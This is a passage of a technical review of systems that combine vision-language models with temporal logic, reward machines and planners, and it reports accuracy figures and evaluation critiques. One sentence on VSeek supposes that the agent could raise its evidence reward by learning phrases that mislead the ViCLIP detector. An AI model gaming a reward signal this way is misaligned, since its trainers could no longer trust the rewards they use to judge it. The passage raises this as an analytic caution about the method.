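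Even the best correlation, 0.62, accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the ratings. Agreement also varied with the number of temporal operators in the prompt. For Gen-3, the correlation fell from 0.60 with one operator to 0.27 with two and −0.01 with three, while for CogVideoX-5B it was highest, at 0.78, with three. Only 20 prompts had three operators, so neither three-operator correlation is reliable, but these are the prompts for which a temporal formula should help most.

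Sharan and colleagues report that NeuS-V's correlation with human ratings is more than five times that of existing metrics. Their main comparison is VBench, a benchmark designed largely to assess visual quality, so it is a weak baseline for judging the order of events. They also tried to isolate the contribution of the logic by having GPT-4o break each prompt into yes/no questions and a VLM score the answers without any formula. This gave weaker correlations, but the VLMs in that test were Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-Video, while the full system used InternVL2-8B. Since Llama 3.2 also did badly inside NeuS-V, the comparison can't separate the effect of the formula from that of the model.

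### Finding the right part of a long video

A formula can also select the relevant part of a video. Sharan and colleagues cite NSVS-TL, a 2024 system from *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding*, which uses a video automaton to find scenes of interest. *NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) uses a video automaton to answer questions about videos up to an hour long, such as what a traveller picked up after boarding a plane and sitting down. A VLM usually receives a few dozen frames spread evenly over the whole video, and these may miss the relevant moment.

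NeuS-QA converts the question into a temporal logic formula, labels the video at three frames per second with InternVL2-8B, and extends the automaton as it goes. When the probability that the video satisfies the formula passes a threshold, it extracts the matching segment with some extra time before and after. A second VLM answers the question from frames of that segment.

Shah and colleagues evaluated the system on the questions in LongVideoBench that depend on what came before or after an event, an object or a piece of text. The figures are percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions:

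| Answering model | Frames from the whole video | Frames chosen by NeuS-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 58.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| Aria | 53.1 | 58.8 |

The gains range from about 6 to 10 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a set of 228 questions, so GPT-4o gave 20 more correct answers. With the selected segment, it answered about 42 questions correctly that it had got wrong from the whole video, and got about 22 wrong that it had previously answered correctly. On CinePile, a benchmark of film scenes, accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL rose by only 3 points, from 50.7% to 53.7%. All these answering models have since been superseded, and newer ones may gain less if they can process more frames at once.

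A further test removed the formula and the automaton and used a VLM to judge whether each segment was relevant to the question. Accuracy fell to 40.1%, below the 49.6% that GPT-4o achieved without any selection. Selection with the formula and automaton was more accurate by a similar margin on videos longer than ten minutes (56.9% against 38.8%) and on shorter ones (61.3% against 42.7%). This test is better evidence for breaking a question into propositions than the corresponding test of NeuS-V, although it doesn't show how much the temporal operators contribute.

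There is some reason to doubt that they contribute much. In the running example, a woman pours hot water over granola, spoons yoghurt into the bowl and then adds a topping. The printed formula is

(*pours water* ∧ *spoons yoghurt*) ∧ F *places topping*,

which, read strictly, requires the pouring and the spooning in the same first frame. The example frames show the two actions at different times, so a strict checker would reject the intended clip. A formula for the order described would be F (*pours water* ∧ F (*spoons yoghurt* ∧ F *places topping*)). In addition, NeuS-QA's segments led to more correct answers than segments that human annotators had marked as relevant (59% against 52%). Shah and colleagues explain this by the surrounding context that their system includes, which suggests that precise boundaries are not the main source of the gain.

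They name missed detections as a key weakness. One missed event can make the whole formula fail, and the risk grows with the number of propositions. If the VLM independently detects each of four events with probability 0.9, it detects all four only 66% of the time. The choice of labeller again made a clear difference. Replacing InternVL2-8B with Qwen2.5-VL lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.3% to 52.6%, even though the selected clips had the same median length.

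### Using the formula to repair a video

A satisfaction probability can also indicate which event is missing. *We'll Fix it in Post* (Choi, Sharan et al., 2025) uses it to correct generated videos without retraining the generator. For each proposition, the paper's system, NeuS-E, sets the confidence to 1 in every frame and recalculates the satisfaction probability. It labels the proposition that produces the largest increase the "weakest".

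If a occurs somewhere in the video with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, and the two are independent, the formula F a ∧ F b holds with probability 0.09. Setting the probability of a to 1 raises this only to 0.10, while setting that of b to 1 raises it to 0.90, so the system should add b. A similar calculation for each frame finds the best moment for b. The system cuts the video there, and the generator produces a new ending from a prompt that stresses the missing event.

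The average NeuS-V score rose from 0.587 to 0.694 for Gen-3, from 0.577 to 0.811 for Pika 2.2, and from 0.499 to 0.628 for CogVideoX-5B. Pika's score was only 0.612 when it generated the events one after another without this diagnosis.

The evaluation is partly circular because NeuS-V both guides the edits and measures the result. Choi and colleagues reply that they use the score only to locate the fault and do not optimise it. But their procedure stops once the score exceeds 0.7, so it can end on a video that the labeller has overrated. Two other tests depend less on NeuS-V. In a blind comparison, people preferred the edited video in 52% of trials and rarely rated it worse. On a separate benchmark, T2V-CompBench, the average score for Pika rose from 0.394 to 0.505, although Pika was the generator that responded best to the edits. The videos seem to improve, but by less than the NeuS-V scores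 suggest.

The diagnosis can't distinguish a missing event from one the VLM fails to recognise. If the VLM never detects "person is standing", the system will keep requesting a standing person in a video that already shows one.

### The formula as a training objective

In all the systems above, each label from the vision model affects only one video. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (Goel, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) uses labels to train a model, so labelling errors can change that model's later behaviour. Its agent, VSeek, answers questions about long videos by writing phrases for a search tool, which returns up to 16 frames at a time from matching clips. The agent then searches again or answers.

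Rewarding only correct answers has a drawback, since the agent may guess correctly without having found the evidence. A language model therefore converts each training question and its correct answer into a temporal logic formula, and a second model checks the formula and requests corrections. The propositions in the formula serve as a checklist. If P is the set of propositions and D_p(o_t) is 1 when a detector finds p in the frames returned by search t, the evidence reward is

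R_evidence = (1 / |P|) × Σ_p max_t D_p(o_t),

which is the share of propositions found at least once. The total reward is 0.7 × R_answer + 0.3 × R_evidence, where R_answer is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer with three of four propositions found earns 0.925, while a wrong answer with all four earns 0.3.

The reward ignores the temporal operators, so it would be the same for F (a ∧ F b) and F (b ∧ F a). Goel and colleagues explain that an agent may reasonably search for a later event first, so they use the logic only to separate the events from their order.

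The trained model was Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small open VLM. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt. The first three benchmarks are the same kind as those used in training, and the last two test transfer to new material.

| Benchmark | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 51.7 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
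| Video-MME | 58.1 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| MLVU | 58.0 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| LVBench (new) | 35.6 | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| CG-Bench-mini (new) | 31.6 | 33.2 | 32.3 |

On four of the five benchmarks, most of the improvement came from training the agent to search at all. The evidence reward raised scores by 0.4 to 2.1 points on familiar benchmarks and lowered them by about 1 point on new ones. Goel and colleagues attribute the drop to search phrases that had become too specific to the training material. The reward improved results with two learning algorithms and worsened them with a third.

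Using ViCLIP to detect propositions in the retrieved frames may also weaken the signal, because the search tool uses the same model to rank clips. If ViCLIP wrongly associates a clip with "adds strawberry", a search for strawberries is likely to return that clip, and the detector is then likely to accept it as evidence. False positives also accumulate over repeated searches, because the reward keeps the best result for each proposition. The agent could raise this part of its reward by learning which phrases mislead ViCLIP, although the larger weight on the correct answer limits how much it would gain.

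## Gemma 4 labelling three simulated environments: method and accuracy

RM-VLM, the system that Parac and Ardon tried on the drawer scene, labels recorded images so that an agent can learn from them. This requires a value for every proposition at every step of thousands of episodes. Gemma-4-31B serves as both the language model that turns task descriptions into propositions and reward machines, and the VLM that then identifies which propositions hold in each image.

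Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with 31 billion parameters. A separate vision encoder of 550 million parameters converts images into tokens. In June 2026, Gemma 4 ranked 43rd on Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. It scored 57 points below the leader, so people should prefer the leader's answer about 58% of the time. The ranking covers only text, so it is weak evidence of how well Gemma 4 labels images.

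Parac and Ardon do not use token probabilities, though running the weights locally would give access to them. Gemma outputs a plain 0 or 1, and later stages of the pipeline account for its measured error rates.

### From task descriptions to propositions

Each environment has four tasks. Gemma receives all four descriptions together and generates one shared set of propositions, so a single labelled dataset can serve every task. The prompt rules out propositions that involve counting, pairs of propositions that negate each other, and preconditions that no task mentions. Gemma then generates a reward machine over the shared propositions for each task, in a separate query.

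Parac and Ardon ran this step ten times per environment and compared the results with propositions written by experts. The two sets can divide up the same facts differently. In a grid world with six objects, for example, Gemma wrote one proposition per object, while the experts used three colours and two shapes. To make the sets comparable, Gemma rewrote each of its propositions as a formula over the expert ones, so "on the red circle" became *on red* ∧ *on a circle*.

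In every run, the generated propositions covered everything the tasks needed. Almost none were superfluous, since the machines generated later used all but one of the 173. One weakness of the test is that Parac and Ardon judged Gemma using translations it wrote itself. Comparing the generated machines with the expert's partly checks those translations, because a wrong translation would usually make the two differ. They matched in 114 of 120 runs, and in the other six the generated machine was malformed.

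### The three environments

Li and colleagues designed the grid world, GeoGrid, for *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. The grid has 8 × 8 cells and contains a circle and a triangle in each of red, green and blue. Their agent received an array listing the colour and shape in each cell. They trained their classifier on 5,000 random episodes of 100 steps each, using labels from hand-written code. Parac and Ardon instead draw the grid as a picture, with the agent's cell in orange and the objects in one of ten fixed layouts.

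OGBench-Scene comes from *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data. A robot arm works at a table with a drawer, a window, a red cube and two buttons, one that locks the drawer and one that locks the window. Parac and Ardon re-rendered the recorded episodes at a higher resolution from the stored simulator states. The arm is transparent in these images, so it hides less of the scene than a real arm would.

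MiniWorld-Pickup is a walled room with three boxes and three balls. The agent sees the room in first person and often can't see most of the objects. An object vanishes when the agent picks it up.

| Environment | Recorded data | Expert-written propositions | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | 1,000 episodes, 46,890 steps | agent is on red, on green, on blue, on a circle, on a triangle | visit red, blue and green objects in that order and never a triangle |
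| OGBench-Scene | 1,000 episodes, 1,000,000 steps | drawer unlocked, window unlocked, drawer open, window fully open, cube in drawer | shut the open drawer and window, then lock both |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | 5,000 episodes, 728,355 steps | agent has just picked up something red, green or blue, a box, a ball | pick up a ball, a box and another ball, in that order |

A script produced the episodes for GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup. At each step, with probability 0.7 in GeoGrid and 0.9 in MiniWorld-Pickup, it moved towards the nearest object that would advance one of the tasks. Otherwise it acted at random. The recordings therefore contain far more of the relevant events than random behaviour would produce.

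### One proposition per query

In GeoGrid and OGBench-Scene, each query covers one proposition and one episode, and begins with the scene description. The GeoGrid description explains that the agent is "on" an object when the shape appears on top of the orange cell. The OGBench-Scene description gives the positions of the drawer, window and buttons and describes what each looks like when open, shut or locked.

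The question follows. For the drawer, it is "Is the drawer open?" The window has to be fully open, so its question adds that a partly open window does not count and that the handle must be all the way down, near the buttons.

The two reference frames come next, one in which the proposition is true and one in which it is false, with a warning that it may be either in the frames to be labelled. The episode's frames come last. Each episode takes five queries, one for each proposition.

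A GeoGrid episode has about 47 steps, and Gemma labels every frame. OGBench-Scene episodes average 1,000 steps, so Gemma labels only every tenth frame and a program interpolates the labels in between. This cuts the number of images by 90% with little loss of accuracy for lasting propositions. If Gemma correctly labels the drawer shut in one sampled frame and open in the next, the drawer opened somewhere in the ten steps between them, so the interpolated labels can be wrong only there.

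Interpolation also spreads each wrong answer over about ten steps, so the labelling errors of neighbouring steps cannot be independent, although independent belief updating assumes they are. Interpolation would fail for pickups, because nine out of ten would happen between sampled frames.

### Asking when an object disappeared

For MiniWorld-Pickup, Parac and Ardon show Gemma every frame of the episode and ask separately when each of the six objects disappears. If the red box disappears at step 80, the program marks both *picked up something red* and *picked up a box* as true at that step.

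Most of the question's wording deals with objects that are out of view. It describes a pickup as two successive frames in which the object is first large and central and then gone, without the camera moving. An object that leaves the picture because the agent turned away does not count. In unclear cases, Gemma should report a pickup if the agent walks right up to an object and no later frame shows it. That rule would be wrong for an agent that approached a box, turned round and never came back. The script that produced the recordings seldom did this, so the rule suits this dataset better than it might suit others.

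Gemma identifies the object the agent picked up, but its timing may be a few frames off. A program therefore moves Gemma's answer to the nearest step at which the agent performed the pickup action, provided that step is within four frames. The action record contains the exact time of each pickup attempt but not which object the agent took. The correction needs no ground truth, since an agent always has a record of its own actions.

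Asking once per object also limits Gemma to six false pickup reports per episode, whereas yes/no questions could produce one at every frame. Its precision and recall on pickups imply a false positive rate of about 0.01% per step, compared with about 0.4% on GeoGrid, where it judges every frame. If the rate on pickups were also 0.4%, with the same recall, about three in ten reported pickups would have been false, because each proposition is true on only about 1% of steps.

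The disadvantage is that queries can be long. Gemma can process 262,144 tokens at once, and an episode can last up to 800 steps, which leaves about 330 tokens per frame in the longest episodes. Eight of the 5,000 episodes did not fit, and Parac and Ardon left them unlabelled.

### Accuracy for each proposition

The table compares Gemma's labels with the simulator's. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives the accuracy of a program that always answers "no".

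| Proposition | Frames where true | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GeoGrid** | | | | | |
| on red | 5.5 | 99.6 | 94.0 | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| on green | 5.1 | 99.7 | 95.1 | 98.7 | 94.9 |
| on blue | 5.1 | 99.7 | 94.7 | 99.1 | 94.9 |
| on a circle | 4.3 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 |
| on a triangle | 11.4 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 98.8 | 88.6 |
| **OGBench-Scene** | | | | | |
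| drawer unlocked | 51.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 48.2 |
| window unlocked | 54.5 | 97.0 | 98.4 | 96.2 | 45.5 |
| drawer open | 31.9 | 74.6 | 56.3 | 90.1 | 68.1 |
| window fully open | 36.1 | 59.0 | 42.8 | 40.3 | 63.9 |
| cube in drawer | 17.0 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 83.0 |
| **MiniWorld-Pickup** | | | | | |
| picked up red | 0.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| picked up green | 0.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 99.2 |
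| picked up blue | 0.8 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.2 |
| picked up a box | 1.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 96.4 | 98.9 |
| picked up a ball | 1.4 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 98.6 |

Gemma's overall accuracy on GeoGrid is 99.6%. Its precision for "on a circle" is only 88.5%, mostly because the agent stood on circles less often than on triangles. The implied false positive rates are similar, at 0.58% for circles and 0.43% for triangles. If the agent had stood on both shapes equally often, Gemma's error rates for circles would have given a precision of about 96%.

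The grid has three objects of each shape, but the agent visits circles less often because two of the four tasks send it only to triangles. Precision therefore depends on the agent's behaviour and will change once a trained agent departs from the script.

Precision also depends on how the designer divides the facts into propositions. The agent is on some object in 15.7% of frames, so each of Gemma's six object propositions would be true in about 2.6% of them on average. With a false positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 99%, their precision would be about 87%, compared with 94.5% for the experts' colours and shapes together. This assumes the more specific questions would produce as many false positives as the general ones, but they might produce fewer.

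The overall accuracy of 85.7% on OGBench-Scene averages three good results and two poor ones. For the window, Gemma's accuracy is 59.0%, lower than the 63.9% achieved by a program that ignores the image. Gemma reports "fully open" in 40% of the frames where that is true and in about 30% of those where it is false. Its labels therefore contain almost no information about the window, since a "yes" raises the probability that the window is fully open only from 36% to 43%, and a "no" lowers it only to 33%.

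Gemma's drawer labels are more useful than their 74.6% accuracy suggests. That accuracy is only 6.5 points better than always answering "no", but nearly all the errors are false positives. Gemma reports an open drawer in about a third of the frames where the drawer counts as shut. Its "no" answers are correct about 94% of the time, but its "yes" answers only 56% of the time. A later stage that accounts for these error rates can therefore rely on a "no" much more than on a "yes".

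### What makes a proposition easy or hard

Gemma labelled some propositions well and others poorly from the same OGBench-Scene frames, so the general difficulty of robot images does not explain the difference. The designers' written hints about red handles and the missing cube reduced the three easy propositions to questions of colour or visibility, a simplification also seen with GPT-4o and the traffic light. Without the hint about the cube, Gemma would have had to judge whether one object was inside another that might be shut.

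An open drawer or window has no such cue. Gemma has to judge how far a part has moved along its track, and the simulator has to apply some threshold to that distance to produce a true or false label. The drawer question doesn't mention a threshold. A drawer that is slightly out is open in ordinary English but may count as shut in the simulator, and Gemma's "yes" would then be a false positive. That would fit the drawer errors, which are mostly false positives, but totals for a whole proposition can't confirm that this is the cause.

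Gemma misses 60% of the cases in which the window is fully open and also makes many false reports of "fully open". A disagreement about the limit can't explain both errors, because too loose a limit would cause few misses and too strict a limit would cause few false reports. Gemma apparently can't determine the position of the handle from these images, even though the question describes it and Gemma has an example of each value.

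Image detail may play a part. Users can set how many tokens Gemma uses for an image, from 70 to 1,120. On InfographicVQA, a test of reading charts and posters, Gemma scored 92.0% with 1,120 tokens and 82.8% with 280. On MMMU Pro, a set of exam questions with pictures, the difference was only about one point. More tokens therefore help with fine detail. However, the frames in OGBench-Scene are only 336 pixels wide, and using more tokens for a small picture adds no detail. Rendering the window larger might help more.

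Parac and Ardon conclude that the method works best when propositions correspond to visually unambiguous states. The pickup results suggest that a proposition can also be easy to label when a still image is ambiguous, provided the designer finds a suitable question. No single frame shows that an object has just disappeared, but Gemma labelled pickups well when it could compare every frame of the episode and had to give only one answer.

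### What still comes from ground truth or experts

Gemma's labels are zero-shot, but the experiments around them still relied on several kinds of outside knowledge:

| Input | Where it comes from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reference images | frames with a known value | two per proposition in GeoGrid and OGBench-Scene |
| Error rates | comparison with true labels on recorded episodes | a true and a false positive rate per proposition |
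| Choice of the final policy | true success in test episodes | 200 to 2,500 episodes per training run |
| Propositions and their questions | experts | five propositions per environment |
| Reward machines and prior probabilities of the labels | experts | one set for each of the 12 tasks |
| Recorded behaviour in GeoGrid and MiniWorld-Pickup | a script that knows the objects' positions and the stage of the task | 6,000 episodes |

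The reference images cost the least. They also have no counterpart in MiniWorld-Pickup, where the question describes a disappearance in words alone.

Estimating error rates takes more labelled data, especially for rare events. Parac and Ardon describe the labelled sample as small, but estimating a recall of about 97% to within three percentage points would take roughly 140 pickups of a green object in MiniWorld-Pickup. An average episode has about 146 steps and only one or two such pickups, so this would mean fully labelling about 120 episodes. A simulator provides these labels automatically, but with a real robot a person would have to watch the episodes.

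Choosing the final policy uses the most ground truth of any step. Parac and Ardon regularly saved and tested a copy of the policy during training, then kept the copy with the highest true success rate. On OGBench-Scene they ran 50 test episodes after every 20,000 training steps, so a run of a million steps used 2,500 episodes with known outcomes before a final test on 200 new ones. The policy is not trained on these outcomes, but they make it possible to keep a good early copy if wrong labels later make the policy worse. All the methods in the comparison had the same help, so it does not favour RM-VLM. A user without access to true success could not select a policy this way and might get worse results from every method.

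Parac and Ardon trained every policy with propositions and machines written by experts, and tested the generated versions by comparing them with the experts'. No experiment in the paper goes all the way from a task description to a trained policy. Malformed machines are a minor risk, because a program can detect most of them and prompt Gemma to try again. Labelling accuracy with generated propositions is harder to predict, because the reported figures apply only to the experts' questions. The prompt for generating propositions calls for only a symbol and a brief description of each, whereas the expert's question about the drawer lock explains what a red handle means.

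## How wording, object states and negation change the answer

Gemma labelled the drawer lock well when the question explained what a red handle means. Parac and Ardon publish their labelling prompts but do not vary them, so it is unknown how Gemma would have answered a bare "Is the drawer unlocked?" They also do not measure whether its answers depend on the scene description, the hints inside the question, the two reference frames, or the instruction to analyse the visual evidence before giving a value.

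Few studies measure how wording affects results in logical pipelines. The same paper makes one controlled comparison of prompts, but those prompts are for writing the reward machine and involve no images. For questions about images, the best evidence comes from benchmarks built for other purposes, mainly robot planning.

### One machine per sub-task or one for the whole task

Parac and Ardon gave Gemma the experts' propositions and used two prompts to have it write reward machines. In one, they told Gemma to write a separate machine for every sub-task that the agent can achieve independently, and a program then combined them. In the other, they told it to write a single machine that handles every valid order of events. Almost all the other instructions were the same. They ran each prompt ten times on each of the 12 tasks and counted a run as correct if the resulting machine completed the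 task on the same label sequences as the expert's machine, up to a length of 15.

| Task | One machine per sub-task | Single machine |
|---|---|---|
| OGBench-Scene: open the drawer and the window | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OGBench-Scene: close both, then lock both | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OGBench-Scene: put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OGBench-Scene: put the cube in the drawer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
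| MiniWorld-Pickup: all six objects in colour order | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: three balls in order, never a box | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The other six tasks | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The totals are 120 of 120 and 87 of 120. The three tasks that failed every time involve both the drawer and the window, which the robot can work on in any order. Putting the cube in the drawer has only one order: unlock, open, insert.

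If the task is to open both a drawer and a window, a single machine that tracks both grows quickly. Suppose the drawer can be locked, unlocked or open. Its own machine has three states and four edges, for unlocking, opening, shutting and locking it. The window's machine is the same size, so the two separate machines have eight edges in total.

A single machine has to track the drawer and the window together, which takes 3 × 3 = 9 states. The four forward steps can occur in six valid orders. The labels for the drawer and the window can also change at the same step, so the machine needs edges for every combination of changes. If the episode ends once both are open, the machine has 37 edges, and one wrong edge can make the whole machine incorrect. The conditions on the edges leaving a state must also be mutually exclusive. From the starting state, for example, the machine needs separate edges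 for "only the drawer is unlocked", "only the window is unlocked" and "both are unlocked".

Tasks with several valid orders don't always cause failures, though. The six objects in the grid world can be visited in colour order in eight ways, and Gemma wrote a correct single machine for this task in all ten runs. The agent stands on one object at a time and can't undo a visit, so 12 forward edges are enough. The failures therefore probably come from lasting conditions that can change together and be reversed. A program can handle those cases by combining small machines.

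### Yes/no questions for a planner

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related use of VLMs. A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It describes the world with predicates, templates such as open(x) that become atomic propositions once a particular object replaces x. It also has rules for when each action is possible and what that action changes.

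In one set of methods, the VLM supplies the truth values. A program converts holding(bowl) into "Is the agent holding a bowl?", and the VLM answers yes or no from the current image. It answers such questions about the starting state and before and after every action. If an answer conflicts with the planner's predicted state, the program checks the whole state again and makes a new plan. In the other set, the VLM receives the goal and a list of actions and chooses which to take.

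The benchmark has 75 tasks with stacks of coloured blocks and 75 in a simulated household, where the robot sees only part of the scene. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with the basic prompts. The researchers chose the five open models as the best of 21 on these same tasks, so their scores may be slightly inflated.

| Models | Blocks: VLM answers questions | Blocks: VLM plans | Household: VLM answers questions | Household: VLM plans |
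|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, average | 47 | 7 | 4 | 39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 13 | 5 | 55 |

Asking models about propositions worked far better than direct planning with the blocks, but far worse in the household. Better vision does not seem to explain the direct planners' success in the household. As a planner, the open model InternVL3.5 38B solved 24% of the household tasks, whether it received the real images or blank ones. Its text input already contained the goal, the results of earlier actions and the simulator's information about objects out of view. When the model had to answer questions about blank images instead, it solved none of the tasks.

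An episode can require up to 120 answers. With 99% accuracy and independent errors, about 30% of episodes that long would be free of mistakes. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to success. On the hardest block problems, InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen3-VL 8B both answered 98% of questions correctly, but InternVL3.5 solved 60% of the problems and Qwen3-VL solved 4%. One possible reason is that the average includes questions about which column is left or right of another, which strong models answer almost perfectly and which no action depends on. A labelling function can likewise have high average accuracy while failing on the one proposition that changes the reward machine's state.

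A wrong "no" about a required condition can block an action the robot needs, and a wrong "yes" can make it attempt an impossible action repeatedly. Merler and colleagues tried to break such loops by adding the model's earlier answers to the prompt after a failed action, with a warning that one or more were very likely wrong. The average success rate stayed at 47% on the block tasks and rose from 4% to 5% on the household tasks.

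### Asking for a reason before the answer

A second variant of the prompt asked the model to write an explanation before answering yes or no. This also changed the average success rate very little, from 47% to 44% with the blocks and from 4% to 6% in the household. The averages hide large effects on particular models and questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to two questions on the simplest block problems.

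| Model | "Topmost in its column?", answer only | Same, reason first | "On another block?", answer only | Same, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 23 | 71 | 93 | 77 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 57 | 83 | 96 | 84 |
| AyaVision 32B | 70 | 73 | 69 | 74 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 8B | 96 | 93 | 98 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

For DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma-3 12B, explaining first helped with the harder question and hurt with the easier one. Merler and colleagues point out that "topmost" can be derived from simpler facts, because a block is topmost if no other block is on it. With three blocks a, b and c, a program could compute

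topmost(a) = ¬on(b, a) ∧ ¬on(c, a).

Gemma-3 12B judged "on" correctly 96% of the time, so if its errors were independent, both answers would be right about 92% of the time. That would be more accurate than asking the direct question, with or without an explanation. The researchers did not test this substitution, and it becomes less attractive as the number of blocks grows.

Some of the apparent effect of writing an explanation may come from DeepSeek-VL2 answering "yes" more often, without any improvement in what it could see. The model tends to answer "no" whatever the question. In a sample problem from Merler and colleagues, the three blocks stand in separate columns, so each is topmost and none is on another. A model that always answered "no" would score 0% on whether a block is topmost and 100% on whether one block is on another, which resembles DeepSeek-VL2's results without an explanation.

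The prompt that asks for a reason also includes a worked example ending in "No". The basic prompt has no example, so the comparison changes two things at once. The questions also differed somewhat between the two prompts, because the answers determine which actions the planner tries next.

On the household tasks, the effect on accuracy varied just as widely. On the hardest ones, explaining first raised InternVL3.5 38B from 46% to 69% and lowered Mistral-Small-3.1 24B from 83% to 67%. GPT-4.1's accuracy barely changed, from 70% to 71%. Gemma-3 27B, one generation older than the Gemma model Parac and Ardon used, gained three points on the simplest tasks and lost nine on the hardest. These results give no reason to assume that the analysis step in Parac and Ardon's labelling prompt helps, and the instruction is worth retesting whenever the labelling model changes.

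### Object states and words without a fixed limit

Recognising an object is easier for these models than recognising its state. *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* (Newman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open models on frames of objects that change, such as a whole apple that becomes a sliced one. The models identified the objects reliably but often confused their states. The researchers attributed this to problems locating objects and connecting properties to the right object, and to a training objective that doesn't force the models to distinguish one state from another.

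*STATUS Bench* (2025), a stricter test from a year later, also had poor results. It organises its data in groups of five linked items and requires a model to solve three related tasks together, so one lucky answer counts for little. Many open models performed at chance level without extra training. Fine-tuning on a related set of 13 million examples raised accuracy to a level comparable with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model.

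ViPlan includes somewhat newer models. The table shows accuracy by predicate on its hardest household tasks, in percent.

| Model | Holding | On top of | Inside | Next to | Reachable | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98 | 94 | 88 | 73 | 63 | 53 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 87 | 93 | 85 | 63 | 50 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 91 | 89 | 93 | 45 | 83 | 88 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3 27B did worst on "open", the proposition from the drawer example. Merler and colleagues attribute low scores on "next to", "open" and "reachable" to ambiguity, since these words leave more to interpretation than "holding". The questions came from fixed templates, and the household prompt doesn't define any of these words.

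The planner's meaning of "reachable" is far from the ordinary one. When the robot goes to one object, every other object becomes unreachable, even one right beside it. If the simulator's labels follow the same rule, a model that sensibly answers "yes" for the nearby object is marked wrong. A written definition could correct that kind of error, but a better view of the scene could not.

The scores for "open" are also hard to interpret because Merler and colleagues do not report how often the containers were open. DeepSeek-VL2's 88% may reflect its tendency to answer "no" in scenes where most containers were shut. GPT-5.2's 53% is low, but it can't be read as random guessing. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so newer models may do better.

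Some mistakes about "open" come from misreading the image rather than from the wording. In one ViPlan failure, a sliding window was already open, but the model answered that it was not. Its explanation was orderly but wrongly described the panes as lined up with the frame, with no visible gap. The planner therefore tried to open the window, which was impossible. Gemma's errors about the OGBench-Scene window may also come from misreading the image, since that question did state a limit.

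Well-chosen reference images could in principle settle the limit of a vague word like "open" more easily than a description. Images of a shut drawer and a fully open one show what the word means, but not whether a drawer pulled out two centimetres counts as open. Two frames just either side of the limit would be more informative. Parac and Ardon do not compare different reference frames or test the prompt without them, and their window labels show that reference images do not always settle the limit.

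### Negated questions

Tests suggest that it is risky to replace a vague positive question with a negative one, such as "Is the window not open?" *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark of 79,000 examples in 18 task variations, drawn from photographs, videos and medical images. In one type of task, the model finds images that match a description with a negation, such as a scene that contains one object but not another. In the other, it chooses the right caption from several, some of them negated. Models often did no better than chance.

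*Bi-MCQ* (2026) describes a strong affirmation bias in these results, meaning that models treat a negated statement much like its positive version. For example, a picture of an open window may get a high image-text similarity score with "a window that is not open" because the phrase still contains "window" and "open".

Models that generate answers also struggle with negation. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) used language models to negate existing questions about images, producing 7,379 two-choice questions. They tested 20 models from families then considered strong, and accuracy was substantially lower than on the original questions. As model size increased, accuracy on the negated questions first fell and then rose.

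That later rise is a reason to be careful about applying these results to current models. Researchers still treated negation as an open problem in 2026. *Bi-MCQ* calls it unresolved, *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) proposes a remedy that uses only prompting, and *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) proposes one that uses positive evidence. But continued interest is weaker evidence than a test of the newest models, and the 2025 scores may well be out of date. Designers can easily avoid the problem because a logical formula has its own symbol for "not".

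### Why "not open" and "closed" come apart

A robot in a kitchen must keep the burner off unless the window is fully open, and must close the window before it leaves. With *open* for "fully open", the rule is

G (¬open → ¬burner) ∧ F (closed ∧ F outside),

where the arrow means "if … then". The first part needs "not open" and the second needs "closed". These are different conditions whenever the window is somewhere in between:

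| Window | open | ¬open | closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| shut | false | true | true |
| half open | false | true | false |
| fully open | true | false | false |

Replacing ¬open with *closed* in the first part would let the robot cook with the window half open. Replacing *closed* with ¬open in the second part would let the robot leave the window half open.

Asking the VLM about both words can also produce inconsistent answers. If the window is half open, it should answer "no" to both "Is the window fully open?" and "Is the window closed?" A model that tends to answer "yes" may do so for both questions, and the labels would then allow the burner and also credit the robot with closing the window. A model that tends to answer "no" gets the half-open window right by accident, but it may also answer "no" to both when the window is shut, in which case the robot never gets credit for closing it.

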